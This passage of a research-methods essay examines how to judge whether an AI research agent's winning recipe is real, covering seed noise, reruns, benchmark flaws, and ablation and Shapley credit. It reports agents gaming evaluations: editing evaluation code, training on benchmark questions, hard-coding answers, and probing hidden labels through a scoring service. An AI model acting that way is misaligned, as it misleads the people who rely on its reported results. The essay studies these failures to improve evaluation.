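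*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from agents that do train models. Earlier researchers had found that agents' results got worse during long searches, and attributed this to overfitting to the validation data. *AIRA2* tested this explanation on 30 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. When the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, performance again peaked early and then declined.

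Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided the labelled data once, at random, and used the same split for every candidate. The agents trained their models on 80% of it. A separate program scored the models on another 10%, whose labels the agents could not see, and these scores guided the search. The program used the last 10% only after the search had ended, to choose the winner.

| Evaluation | Average percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
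|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own models | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The percentile rank shows where the agent would have placed among the competition's entrants. The fixed evaluation improved it by 15.0 points after 24 hours of searching and 19.7 after 72, with standard errors of about 4 points on each average. The text of *AIRA2* gives slightly smaller improvements of 13.0 and 18.4 points. With self-reported scores, the percentile rank did not improve between 24 and 72 hours.

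Choosing the winner by the scores that had guided the search gave almost the same results as choosing it on the separate 10%, and the results still improved over time. If the agents had overfitted the data that guided the search, their test results should eventually have fallen. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation. This seems right for searches of this length, though they note that overfitting may still become a problem with more computing power. The new evaluation both fixed the split and took the scoring away from the agents, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

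### Agents that measured the noise

A research agent can guard against lucky results if it knows how noisy its scores are. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 attempts, lasting up to eight days, in which 18 AI models tried to train a small GPT model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The instructions included a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent made its own measurement of the noise, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results.

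In 42 attempts, the agent also discovered that scores vary even when the recipe and seed stay the same, because graphics processors do not always compute in exactly the same way. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out of the instructions. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences by running two recipes with the same seed. It still needs other seeds to find out whether a difference holds more generally.

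The more successful agents tried borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when more seeds seemed worthwhile given their estimate of the noise. Weaker agents abandoned whole families of ideas after a single seed. This does not prove that measuring the noise caused the better results, since a more capable model might both measure the noise and get better results for other reasons.

To set a record, the agent had to train the recipe on eight seeds that it could not change and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand times. Its earlier project of about 10,000 runs also required a statistical threshold, to prevent what Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) calls "seed hacking".

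Even a strict threshold gives less protection against luck when an agent submits many recipes. If each of 100 recipes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, assuming the results are independent. Fixing the seeds stops an agent from choosing lucky ones, but an agent that tests many variants on the same eight seeds may gradually adapt its recipe to them. A final test on eight new seeds would guard against that.

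### Rerunning the finalists

A remedy that takes little compute is to rerun a short list of the best recipes with new seeds and new data. In the running example, running the top 10 on eight new seeds each would take 80 runs, or 8% of the compute used in the original search. The average of eight runs has a standard error of 0.3/√8 = 0.11 points, small enough to distinguish a real gain of 1.5 points from no gain.

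The new averages should leave out the original scores, because those scores were used to pick the finalists. Choosing the best of 10 new averages reintroduces a small winner's curse, at most about 0.16 points. One more set of runs of the chosen recipe would remove it. New data matters as much as new seeds, because a recipe that has adapted to the old validation set may score just as high there with new seeds. Testing only on new data is not enough either, since a model that is good because of a lucky seed may do just as well on it.

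Hu and Tang tested a small version of this remedy by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the search had never used. This took a tenth of the resources used by the search. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. But requiring each winning rewrite to pass a second check during the search did not lead to better final instructions than keeping the best score.

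Suppose the reruns confirm that the winner in the example averages 51.5. Seed luck is then no longer a plausible explanation for the remaining 1.5 points, but every rerun includes both change A and change B, so the new scores cannot show which of them helped or how. The reruns also do not rule out a fault in the benchmark, which could raise the recipe's score on every seed and on any new data with the same fault.

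## Winning through a flaw in the test

A recipe can beat the baseline on every seed and still be no better at the job people wanted it for. People can judge whether it won for the wrong reason only after someone states what the score is for. A recipe wins for the wrong reason to the extent that its advantage comes from something that raises the score without serving that purpose. Unlike a lucky seed, a flaw in the test raises the score on every rerun.

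Woodward's what-if questions suggest a way to measure how much of a gain came from a flaw in the test. If people could repair the flaw and change nothing else, that part of the gain would disappear. In the running example, change A adds 1.5 points to the benchmark score, and it could do so in at least four ways without making the model more useful.

| Flaw | How change A could gain 1.5 points | What would reveal it |
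|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | A adds training documents that contain some of the benchmark's questions and answers | The gain disappears on questions written after the documents |
| Exploitable scorer | A makes answers longer, and the scorer accepts any answer that contains the right word | The gain disappears when a person marks the same answers |
| Pattern peculiar to one dataset | A makes the model prefer the longest option, which in this benchmark is usually correct | The gain disappears on a benchmark that other people built in another way |
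| Cost the metric ignores | A trains the model on little except benchmark-style questions | The gain remains, but the model gets worse at other tasks |

### Leaked answers and exploitable scorers

Some leaks are blatant. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents had to fine-tune small language models for a given benchmark, one agent loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA and repeated them ten times in the training data. Others are part of the data itself, and an agent can exploit them with ordinary modelling. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted leaks of this kind in small prediction tasks. In one task, the number to predict was

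target = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x is a list of 50 measurements, βᵀx is the part a model can learn from them, and bₑ is an offset that belongs to the source of the example, such as a particular user or device. The measurements contain no information about the offset. But the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a source's offset by averaging its training targets. The hidden test contained only new sources, for which that lookup is useless.

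AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking, or raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. On the two tasks with planted leaks, the typical prediction error was 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public data in the runs judged to be hacks, and 0.012 higher in the others. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference partly reflects how they classified the runs. Still, a leak should produce a large gap between public and hidden results.

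A fresh test set exposes a leak only if the fresh data does not share it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce a published result on classifying noisy signals, using data it generated itself. It produced each class of signal from a formula with its own range of settings, then added noise. Later it "idealized" the signals by fitting the same formula to them, which recovered the settings that defined the classes. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, the same 28.8-point gain as in the published result, and the agent took the match as confirmation. New signals from the same generator would have produced the same apparent confirmation, but real signals might not have.

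An agent can exploit a scorer by tampering with it. In an early version of *PostTrainBench*, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its results. An agent can also exploit a scorer that works as designed. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had agents build benchmarks that other agents would find difficult. If builders were scored only on how badly the other agents did, a builder could win by setting impossible tasks, and a broken answer key would look the same as a hard question. Li and colleagues therefore ran each builder's reference solution through the grader and required it to score at least 0.9. They also had AI judges check whether the tasks were valid, and tested the benchmarks on models that had taken no part in the search, in case a benchmark was hard only for the models it had been tuned against.

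### Patterns in the data and costs outside the score

The best-known examples of exploiting patterns in a dataset come from models rather than recipe searches. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

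Research agents can tune a recipe to one dataset in a similar way, even when they obey the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The researchers scored each program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006. Programs from the 446 runs that followed the rules beat the starting program by an average of 0.0280 on a million hidden flights from the same year, but by only 0.0092 on flights from 2007.

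Results on the hidden 2006 flights gave almost no sign that the gain would shrink. Runs that did well on the data the agents could see also did well on the hidden data, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in the main experiment, but the correlation between the two years was 0.38. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test why the gain shrank, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from quirks of the 2006 data and how much from real changes in air travel.

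Harms that the score doesn't measure are harder to look for, because somebody has to think of them before they can measure them. A 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in trials with users, but it made the model more sycophantic, which those evaluations did not track. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a later set of searches for safer training methods in which all ten winners lowered the model's score for following instructions, but by too little to fail the capability check.

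A narrow score can also make an agent look better than it is when compared with people. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent trained Google's small model Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, where Google's own tuned version scored 67%. But Google's version also had to chat, reason and write code, while the agent's version could lose those abilities without lowering its score.

### When a trick is legitimate

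Geirhos and colleagues write that what counts as the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Suppose a company needs to sort a single archive of old documents and will never use the model again. If nearly everything from one scanner is an invoice, a recipe that trains the model to recognise the scanner is good for this company but bad for anyone who wants to recognise invoices elsewhere.

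A single program can combine real improvements with exploitation of the test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote software that identifies which Quran verses a person is reciting from an error-prone transcript. On the recordings that guided the search, Codex's average error was 0.0071 and Claude's was 0.0783. Much of Codex's advantage came from memorising answers. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one mapped a particular garbled transcript straight to the right verse.

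But Askarbekuly and colleagues accepted some hard-coding. Some chapters of the Quran open with one of 14 combinations of letter names, and a program can list them because the text will not change. A list of garbled transcripts from past recordings doesn't help people who recite into the app, because their recordings will be new.

They then repeated the experiment with a held-out test, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers and Codex's tenfold lead both disappeared. Codex still did somewhat better on the main parts of the held-out score, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. An agent that cheats on a flawed test may therefore also be able to write the better program, and it is impossible to tell from the flawed score how much of its lead comes from cheating and how much from the program.

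In the main part of the flight-delay experiment, five of 312 runs broke the rules by adding the labelled evaluation data to their training data. They scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293 on the hidden flights, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. The hidden flights were not in their training data, and they stayed well ahead on the 2007 flights too, which suggests that the extra, more recent data made their models better. An airline would probably be happy with these models, but someone comparing the agents' ideas on equal data would disqualify the runs, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did. It helps to write down the purpose of the search before it starts, because afterwards people can usually think of some purpose that the winner serves.

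### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Agents found several of these flaws in a single project at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how the researchers gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is less capable. People may one day be in the teacher's position. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) had proposed studying the problem with a small model in place of the people.

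1. Researchers train the small model on correct labels. Its test accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The small model labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. The larger model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

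PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. With a gap of 20 percentage points, each point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so dividing by the gap magnifies noise as well as progress. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they added a term to the objective that encouraged confident predictions.

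Wen and colleagues used much smaller models, with 0.5 billion weights for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, but they shared findings and code. They had no access to the correct labels and sent their predictions to a separate scoring service, which returned the PGR.

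The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of work in total and at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit as often as they liked, so the test data in effect became validation data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, and the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The human baseline also came from far fewer hours of work.

### Two of the methods

Wen and colleagues considered most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive. MDL Curriculum, which reached 0.68, is easy to follow. The student makes two passes over the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then three passes over all the examples at half the learning rate. The teacher's confident labels are more likely to be right, so the student first learns a mostly correct pattern, and the lower learning rate makes it harder for the noisier labels to undo that learning. A person could have proposed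 this method and predicted that it would help.

Overlap Density, which reached 0.75, is one that Wen and colleagues call alien. It changes only which examples the student sees. The method rates each example on four things:

- how well a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the strong model's internal representation of the example;
- how many of the examples with the most similar representations have the same label;
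- how closely those neighbours are packed around it;
- how near the teacher's confidence is to a target of about 89%.

The method adds up the ratings, keeps the top half of the examples with the two classes balanced, and trains the student only on those. There is some rationale for each rating. If a label fits the way the strong model already groups examples, it is less likely to be one of the teacher's mistakes. According to comments in the published pseudocode, a teacher that is too confident may be relying on a shortcut, and one that is too uncertain is producing noise. But MDL Curriculum starts with the teacher's most confident labels, while Overlap Density gives such labels lower ratings. Both methods beat the human baseline by a wide margin, so nobody could have predicted which of the two approaches to expect from a general belief about confident labels.

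### Shortcuts nobody predicted

The project also had two smaller tasks, in which the student judged whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. Wen and colleagues had tried to make these tasks hard to exploit. In the programming data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not do well just by recognising hard problems.

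The agents also found that in mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and choose that answer. The programming solutions came from several language models, as a precaution against the stylistic habits of any one of them. An agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were right more often.

Agents also exploited the scoring service. Some inferred hidden labels from how the score changed when they altered their submissions. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each choice passes a little information about the hidden labels to the next model, so this is more than ordinary luck.

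On the programming task, agents wrote tests and ran the solutions to see whether they worked. This is an excellent way to find out whether code is correct, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment, which simulates a future in which people can't check answers this way.

The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of searching. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

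Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, states that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, so the shortcuts do not invalidate the results. That is a fair reply for the shortcuts they detected, but because they predicted none of them, they can't be very confident that they found every shortcut. As a further safeguard, they ran the main search on the chat data because it had proved harder to exploit than the other two tasks.

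### What transferred

Stronger evidence comes from two of the methods that the agents developed on the chat data, which Wen and colleagues then applied to mathematics and programming. They let themselves retune settings but not add or remove parts, so a trick that worked only on the chat data would have been unlikely to help.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which Anthropic says is twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. So most of the best method's advantage on the chat data is unlikely to be luck or a quirk of that dataset.

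The second method's failure does not show that it won on the chat data for the wrong reason. The method depends heavily on the strong model's own predictions before any training, which were much poorer for programming than for mathematics. People can therefore check those predictions before using the method on a new task.

The researchers also tried a method called EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine each of the teacher's labels with the strong model's prediction, and trains the student on the resulting probabilities. It updates its estimates twice during training, using the student's predictions. The best configuration raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

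Wen and colleagues think the model's opinions about which response was better were too weak a signal to correct the labels when they asked it only for a single-token choice between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial, EM Posterior, as the agents' most effective, but it scored 0.78 in the chat search, while the top method scored 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the top method would do in production.

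### Why out-of-distribution tests missed some tricks

Researchers usually look for shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differs systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved.

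Wen and colleagues included out-of-distribution tests from the start. The programming problems were harder ones from the same collection, and the mathematics problems came from a different competition. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data still did well on these problems.

The likely reason is that the new problems differed in ways that left the patterns intact. Even when problems are harder, the most frequent answer can still usually be correct, and a solution can still carry the style of the model that wrote it. To expose a shortcut, a test has to change how the shortcut relates to the right answer, as moving the stars and moons did. For programming, the researchers could have taken equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each language model, but they would have had to know about the shortcut first.

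When nobody knows what the shortcut is, it is probably best to test on data that other people made in a different way, since it is less likely to contain the same accidental patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They also recommend letting agents use several datasets during the search so that a trick that works on only one of them raises the score less.

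### Whether people could understand the methods

Wen and colleagues report that people can still understand the agents' methods, which use familiar ideas such as consistency checks, probability theory and the way a model's errors change during training. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the methods than they would have spent inventing them. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if searches keep rewarding only results, and suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

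Following a method's steps does not always reveal why it won. The fact that the most frequent answer is often correct fully explains the score of the shortcut in mathematics. The researchers can follow Overlap Density just as easily, but they cannot tell from its PGR of 0.75 which of the four ratings produced that result, or whether the student would have learned as much from the same number of examples picked by one rating alone.

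## What ablations show about a winning recipe

To find out which of Overlap Density's four ratings mattered, someone could drop one rating at a time, retrain the student and compare the scores. This is called an ablation. Ablations address the third of the five questions about a winner, which component made the difference. They give a clear answer when one change produces the whole improvement, as change A did in earlier versions of the running example. When the effects of the changes depend on each other, the answer depends on how the experimenter divides the credit.

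### Dividing the credit

Suppose instead that reruns on many seeds give these averages:

| Recipe | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0 |
| A alone | 50.2 |
| B alone | 50.1 |
| A and B (the winner) | 51.5 |

Let f(S) be the average score of the baseline plus a set of changes S. The most common ablation, leave-one-out, takes one change out of the winner:

leave-one-out credit for i = f(all changes) − f(all changes except i)

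It credits A with 51.5 − 50.1 = 1.4 points and B with 51.5 − 50.2 = 1.3. Together that makes 2.7 points, although the winner gained only 1.5, because both changes get full credit for the part of the gain that needs both. Add-one-in starts from the other end:

add-one-in credit for i = f(i alone) − f(no changes)

Now A gets 0.2 points and B gets 0.1, which leaves 1.2 points of the gain unexplained.

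The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a cumulative form of add-one-in, where changes are added one after another and each gets credit for the increase it brings. The credits add up to the whole gain, but they depend on the order. For example, A gets 0.2 and B gets 1.3 if A is added first, but A gets 1.4 and B gets 0.1 if B is added first. A search that builds each recipe on the last one it kept assigns credit the same way, so the gain it records for each change depends partly on when the agent tried that change.

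A full factorial experiment runs every combination of changes, which means 2ⁿ recipes for n changes. It lets the experimenter calculate the interaction, the amount by which two changes together do better or worse than the sum of their separate effects. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, trains eight combinations of three components on equal budgets and uses this formula:

interaction = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(no changes)

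In the running example, the interaction between A and B is 51.5 − 50.2 − 50.1 + 50.0 = 1.2 points. The gain of 1.5 points therefore consists of 0.2 from A, 0.1 from B and 1.2 that appears only when both are present.

Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory, averages a change's cumulative credit over every possible order. For n changes,

Shapley credit for i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)],

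where the sum runs over every set S of the other changes, and |S| is the number of changes in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. With two changes there are only two orders, so A gets (0.2 + 1.4)/2 = 0.8 and B gets (0.1 + 1.3)/2 = 0.7. As Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) explain in *HyperSHAP*, this amounts to splitting each interaction equally among the changes involved. A gets its own 0.2 plus half of the 1.2.

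| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Add-one-in | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shapley | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Shapley credits add up to the right total, but they hide the most important fact about this winner, which is that most of its gain requires both A and B. Two unrelated changes worth 0.8 and 0.7 points would get the same credits, but deleting B would then lose 0.7 points instead of 1.3. An engineer can't distinguish these cases from a single credit per change, so a report on the winner should include the interaction or all four averages.

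Changes can also duplicate each other. If A alone, B alone and the two together all averaged 51.5, leave-one-out would show no effect for either, and deleting both on that evidence would lose the whole gain. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends models for a task, has two inputs that partly duplicate each other. A model's name and its description each helped on their own but added less in combination, which leave-one-out obscured and a Shapley analysis revealed. Wever and colleagues found something similar when they explained a tuned Transformer. An ablation attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. It correctly identified what this winner relied on, but tuning the optimizer's momentum could have achieved a similar improvement.

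Whether two changes interact also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose each change alone cuts training time by 20%, from 100 seconds to 80, and together they cut it to 64. In seconds, they interact, because together they save 36 seconds, 4 less than the sum of their separate savings. In percentages, they don't, because each still cuts the time by 20% when the other is present.

### The cost of an ablation

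Because scores vary with the seed, each recipe in an ablation needs several runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two recipes, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of seeds per recipe is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ = 0.3, it takes about 36 seeds per recipe to detect that A alone adds 0.2 points, or 72 runs in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

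An interaction combines four noisy averages, so detecting one takes twice as many seeds per recipe as detecting a difference of the same size between two recipes, and it takes four recipes instead of two. In the running example, eight seeds for each of the four recipes, or 32 runs, would be enough because the interaction is so large. Its standard error would be about 0.21 points, far below its size of 1.2. The same runs would leave a standard error of 0.15 on A's solo effect, too large to distinguish 0.2 from zero.

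The winner of the Parameter Golf search contained 36 successive changes. If each change's effect were as small relative to the noise as A's solo effect, leave-one-out would need 36 seeds for each of 37 recipes. That is 1,332 runs, more than the 900 trials in the search. The statistical guide recommends a correction when testing many components, because a few will seem to matter by chance. The simplest correction would roughly double the number of seeds. A full factorial experiment on 36 changes would need about 69 billion recipes.

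Researchers can reduce the number of runs in several ways, but each loses some information. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components with eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs do not distort the estimate for any single component. However, this design cannot separate an interaction between two of the components from an interaction between the other two, which is a serious limitation if the gain comes from an interaction.

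Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, move from the default settings to the winning ones one change at a time. In each round they try every remaining change and keep the one that helps most. For p changes, this requires testing at most p(p + 1)/2 recipes, or 666 for 36 changes. They tested the method on solvers that an automatic tuner had sped up for logic, optimization and planning problems. In all five cases, the tuner had changed between 20 and 35 settings, but between one and four of them accounted for more than 95% of the improvement.

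The most extreme case was SPEAR, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The tuner changed 21 settings, but one of them, the rule for choosing which variable to try next, accounted for 99.92% of the improvement. Fawcett and Hoos counted each unsolved problem as ten times the time limit, so a few failures dominated the average behind that percentage. The median time on the test problems was about the same before and after tuning. The rule evidently mattered a great deal on hard problems, and the other 20 settings may have had effects that don't show up in this average.

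A path can also mislead when changes interact. In the running example, A helps slightly more at the start, so the path adds it first and credits it with 0.2 points and B with the remaining 1.3. Fawcett and Hoos also run the path backwards as a check, but here the backward path removes B first and assigns the same credit.

Switching off part of a trained model without retraining it takes even less compute. *TopoSHAP* (2026) compared this method with retraining on models for networked data, training a separate model for each of the 64 combinations of six kinds of connection, in twelve settings with three seeds each. Shapley credits from the retrained models correlated at only 0.23 with those from switching parts off. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the data and scoring, but the two methods also measure different things, because a trained model may rely heavily on a part that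 it would have learned to do without if it had been trained without it.

### Importance across a whole search

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, reuses the hundreds or thousands of runs that the search has already completed. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) introduced a fast version for hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as batch size and learning rate.

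1. They fit a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to the settings and scores that the search recorded. It predicts the score of any combination, including ones that the search never tried.
2. For each value of one setting, they average the predicted score over all values of the other settings.
3. They measure how much these averages vary, and divide by the total variance of the predictions. The result is the setting's importance.
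4. For a pair of settings, they first subtract what each explains alone. What remains is the interaction.

If V is the total variance and V_U is the part due to a group of settings U, then

V = Σ V_U and importance of U = V_U / V.

Researchers checked the method on a program that finds topics in documents, for which others had already tested all 288 combinations of three settings. Batch size explained 65% of the variation in the score, and its interaction with the rate at which the program forgets old information explained another 18%. For running time, the forgetting rate mattered most, explaining 54% of the variation. So the most important setting depended on which of the two was measured.

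Functional ANOVA explains why the recipes in a search score differently from each other, which is a different question from why one of them beat the baseline. In the running example, the four recipes average 50.45, and their scores have a variance of 0.3725. Recipes with A average 0.8 points more than those without it, which accounts for 0.16 of that 0.3725. B accounts for 0.1225, and the interaction between A and B accounts for 0.09.

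| Source | Share of variance across the four recipes | Share of the winner's gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 13% |
| B | 33% | 7% |
| Interaction | 24% | 80% |

Both columns are correct. Functional ANOVA measures each effect from the average of all recipes, but an engineer asking why the winner beat the baseline wants each effect measured from the baseline.

A setting can explain most of the variation in performance across a search without explaining why the winner beat the baseline. Suppose a bad learning rate ruins half the runs, but the baseline and the winner both use the same good one. The learning rate will explain most of the variation, but none of the winner's gain. Hutter and colleagues found cases like this. For the optimization program CPLEX on one set of problems, individual settings explained 55% of the variation in performance, but the most important ones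 were best left at their defaults. When the analysis covered only improvements over the default, individual settings explained 5% of the variation.

The share of variance also depends on the list of options. Wever and colleagues give an example with two settings that each add exactly one point when set correctly. If one has two options and the other has ten, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09. The second looks much less important only because most of its options are equally bad.

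Later methods address parts of this problem. *PED-ANOVA* (2023) can measure a setting's importance among just the good recipes. For example, it compares the learning rates in the top 10% of recipes with those in the top 50%. If the two distributions look alike, the learning rate does little to separate very good recipes from fairly good ones. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) extends this to settings that depend on another choice, such as the number of layers, which exists only if the model is a neural network. Older methods could attribute the advantage of choosing a neural network to the number of layers. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) applies the same division of variance to choices in data analysis, using the results of every combination instead of a random forest's predictions.

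All of these methods require every recipe to have values for the same list of settings. An agent that freely rewrites the training code may not produce such a list.

### The 94% in a search of 10,469 experiments

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments that agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose among six backbones, which are pretrained networks that turn video frames into numbers, and five encoders, which relate the frames to one another over time. They also chose the loss function, the learning rate and other settings. Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variance in performance and concludes that the agents were doing more than tuning settings.

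The 94% comes from 838 of the experiments, all run after people had fixed several bugs. Li sorted them into 12 groups by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = variance between the groups / total variance.

The result depends heavily on which recipes the agents chose to run. When Li took ten runs from each of 11 groups, so that each group counted equally, architecture explained 50%. All of the top 100 recipes used the V-JEPA 2 backbone, while 92% of the bottom 100 used versions of DINOv3. Among the 2,039 experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%.

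The analysis gives a good reason to avoid DINOv3 on this task but explains little about why the winner won. The three best recipes scored 0.9245, 0.9206 and 0.9203, and all three used V-JEPA 2 with the Zipformer encoder, so architecture in Li's sense explains none of the differences between them. (Li's analysis of the later runs includes scores as high as 0.990, which are hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.9245.) V-JEPA 2's advantage may not carry over to other data. In 31 runs on another collision dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variance, but a different backbone was best.

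Bugs in the code could have made an ablation misleading. For much of the search, the code ignored the recipe's choice of loss function and used one method of combining frames even when the recipe specified another. An ablation of either setting would have found no effect, and a reader could have concluded that the setting did not matter. Another bug contaminated the evaluation data for 8,730 experiments. The best score rose from 0.8478 before the first repair to 0.9245 after the last, and Li attributes most of the improvement over the full search to the repairs. The agents could write a correct specification but had no way to verify that the code followed it.

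Researchers can also ablate the search itself. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran 3,106 experiments with a version of Karpathy's autoresearch. Some agents could change anything in the training file, while others could change settings such as the learning rate but not the architecture. On English text, the freedom to change the architecture accounted for 81% of the improvement over the default. That 81% is what remained after subtracting the improvement from settings alone, so it includes any interaction between settings and architecture. On text descriptions of molecules, the restricted agents did better than the unrestricted ones.

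Wijaya also trained the winning architectures on one another's data, and their scores were never more than 1% worse than those of the architecture that had won on that data. Wijaya concludes that the winners differed mostly because of the path each search took, not because the data required different architectures. This is plausible, but 1% is a large margin when the whole improvement on English text was about 2.6% and all the methods were within 0.3% of each other on proteins.

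### Keeping the changes apart during the search

If changes are hard to separate afterwards, a search can keep them separate from the start. In July 2026, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, tried this on ten tasks from Matbench, a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials. The models were mostly ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. Separate searches could change only one part of the recipe each:

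- the features, which are hand-built descriptions of a material;
- the model;
- the representation, which encodes the chemical elements as lists of numbers;
- the training data, on the four tasks that gave only a chemical formula.

The other six tasks also gave the crystal structure. There were seven searches and 701 attempts in total. To score an attempt, the evaluator divided the available data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. Once a search ended, Ning and colleagues froze its winning code. For each task, they used the scores from the search to choose among the frozen winners and the baseline, and only then tested all of them on an outer holdout that no agent had seen.

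On nine of the ten tasks, the chosen option was also the best on the holdout. Random matching would have produced about 2.3 agreements on average, and nine or more only about one time in 700. The exception was the task of predicting how easily a material splits into thin layers. The chosen features had reduced the error from 42.85 to 38.79 during the search, but the baseline had the lower error on the holdout (25.53 against 26.11). That holdout had only 128 examples, so the reversal may be noise.

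Across the six crystal tasks, the best new representation also reduced the error by 1.4% on average during the search but increased it by 3.0% on the holdout. Most of the increase came from the two smallest datasets. If a single search had been free to change every part of the recipe, the winning recipe might have included this representation, with gains from the other parts hiding the harm it did.

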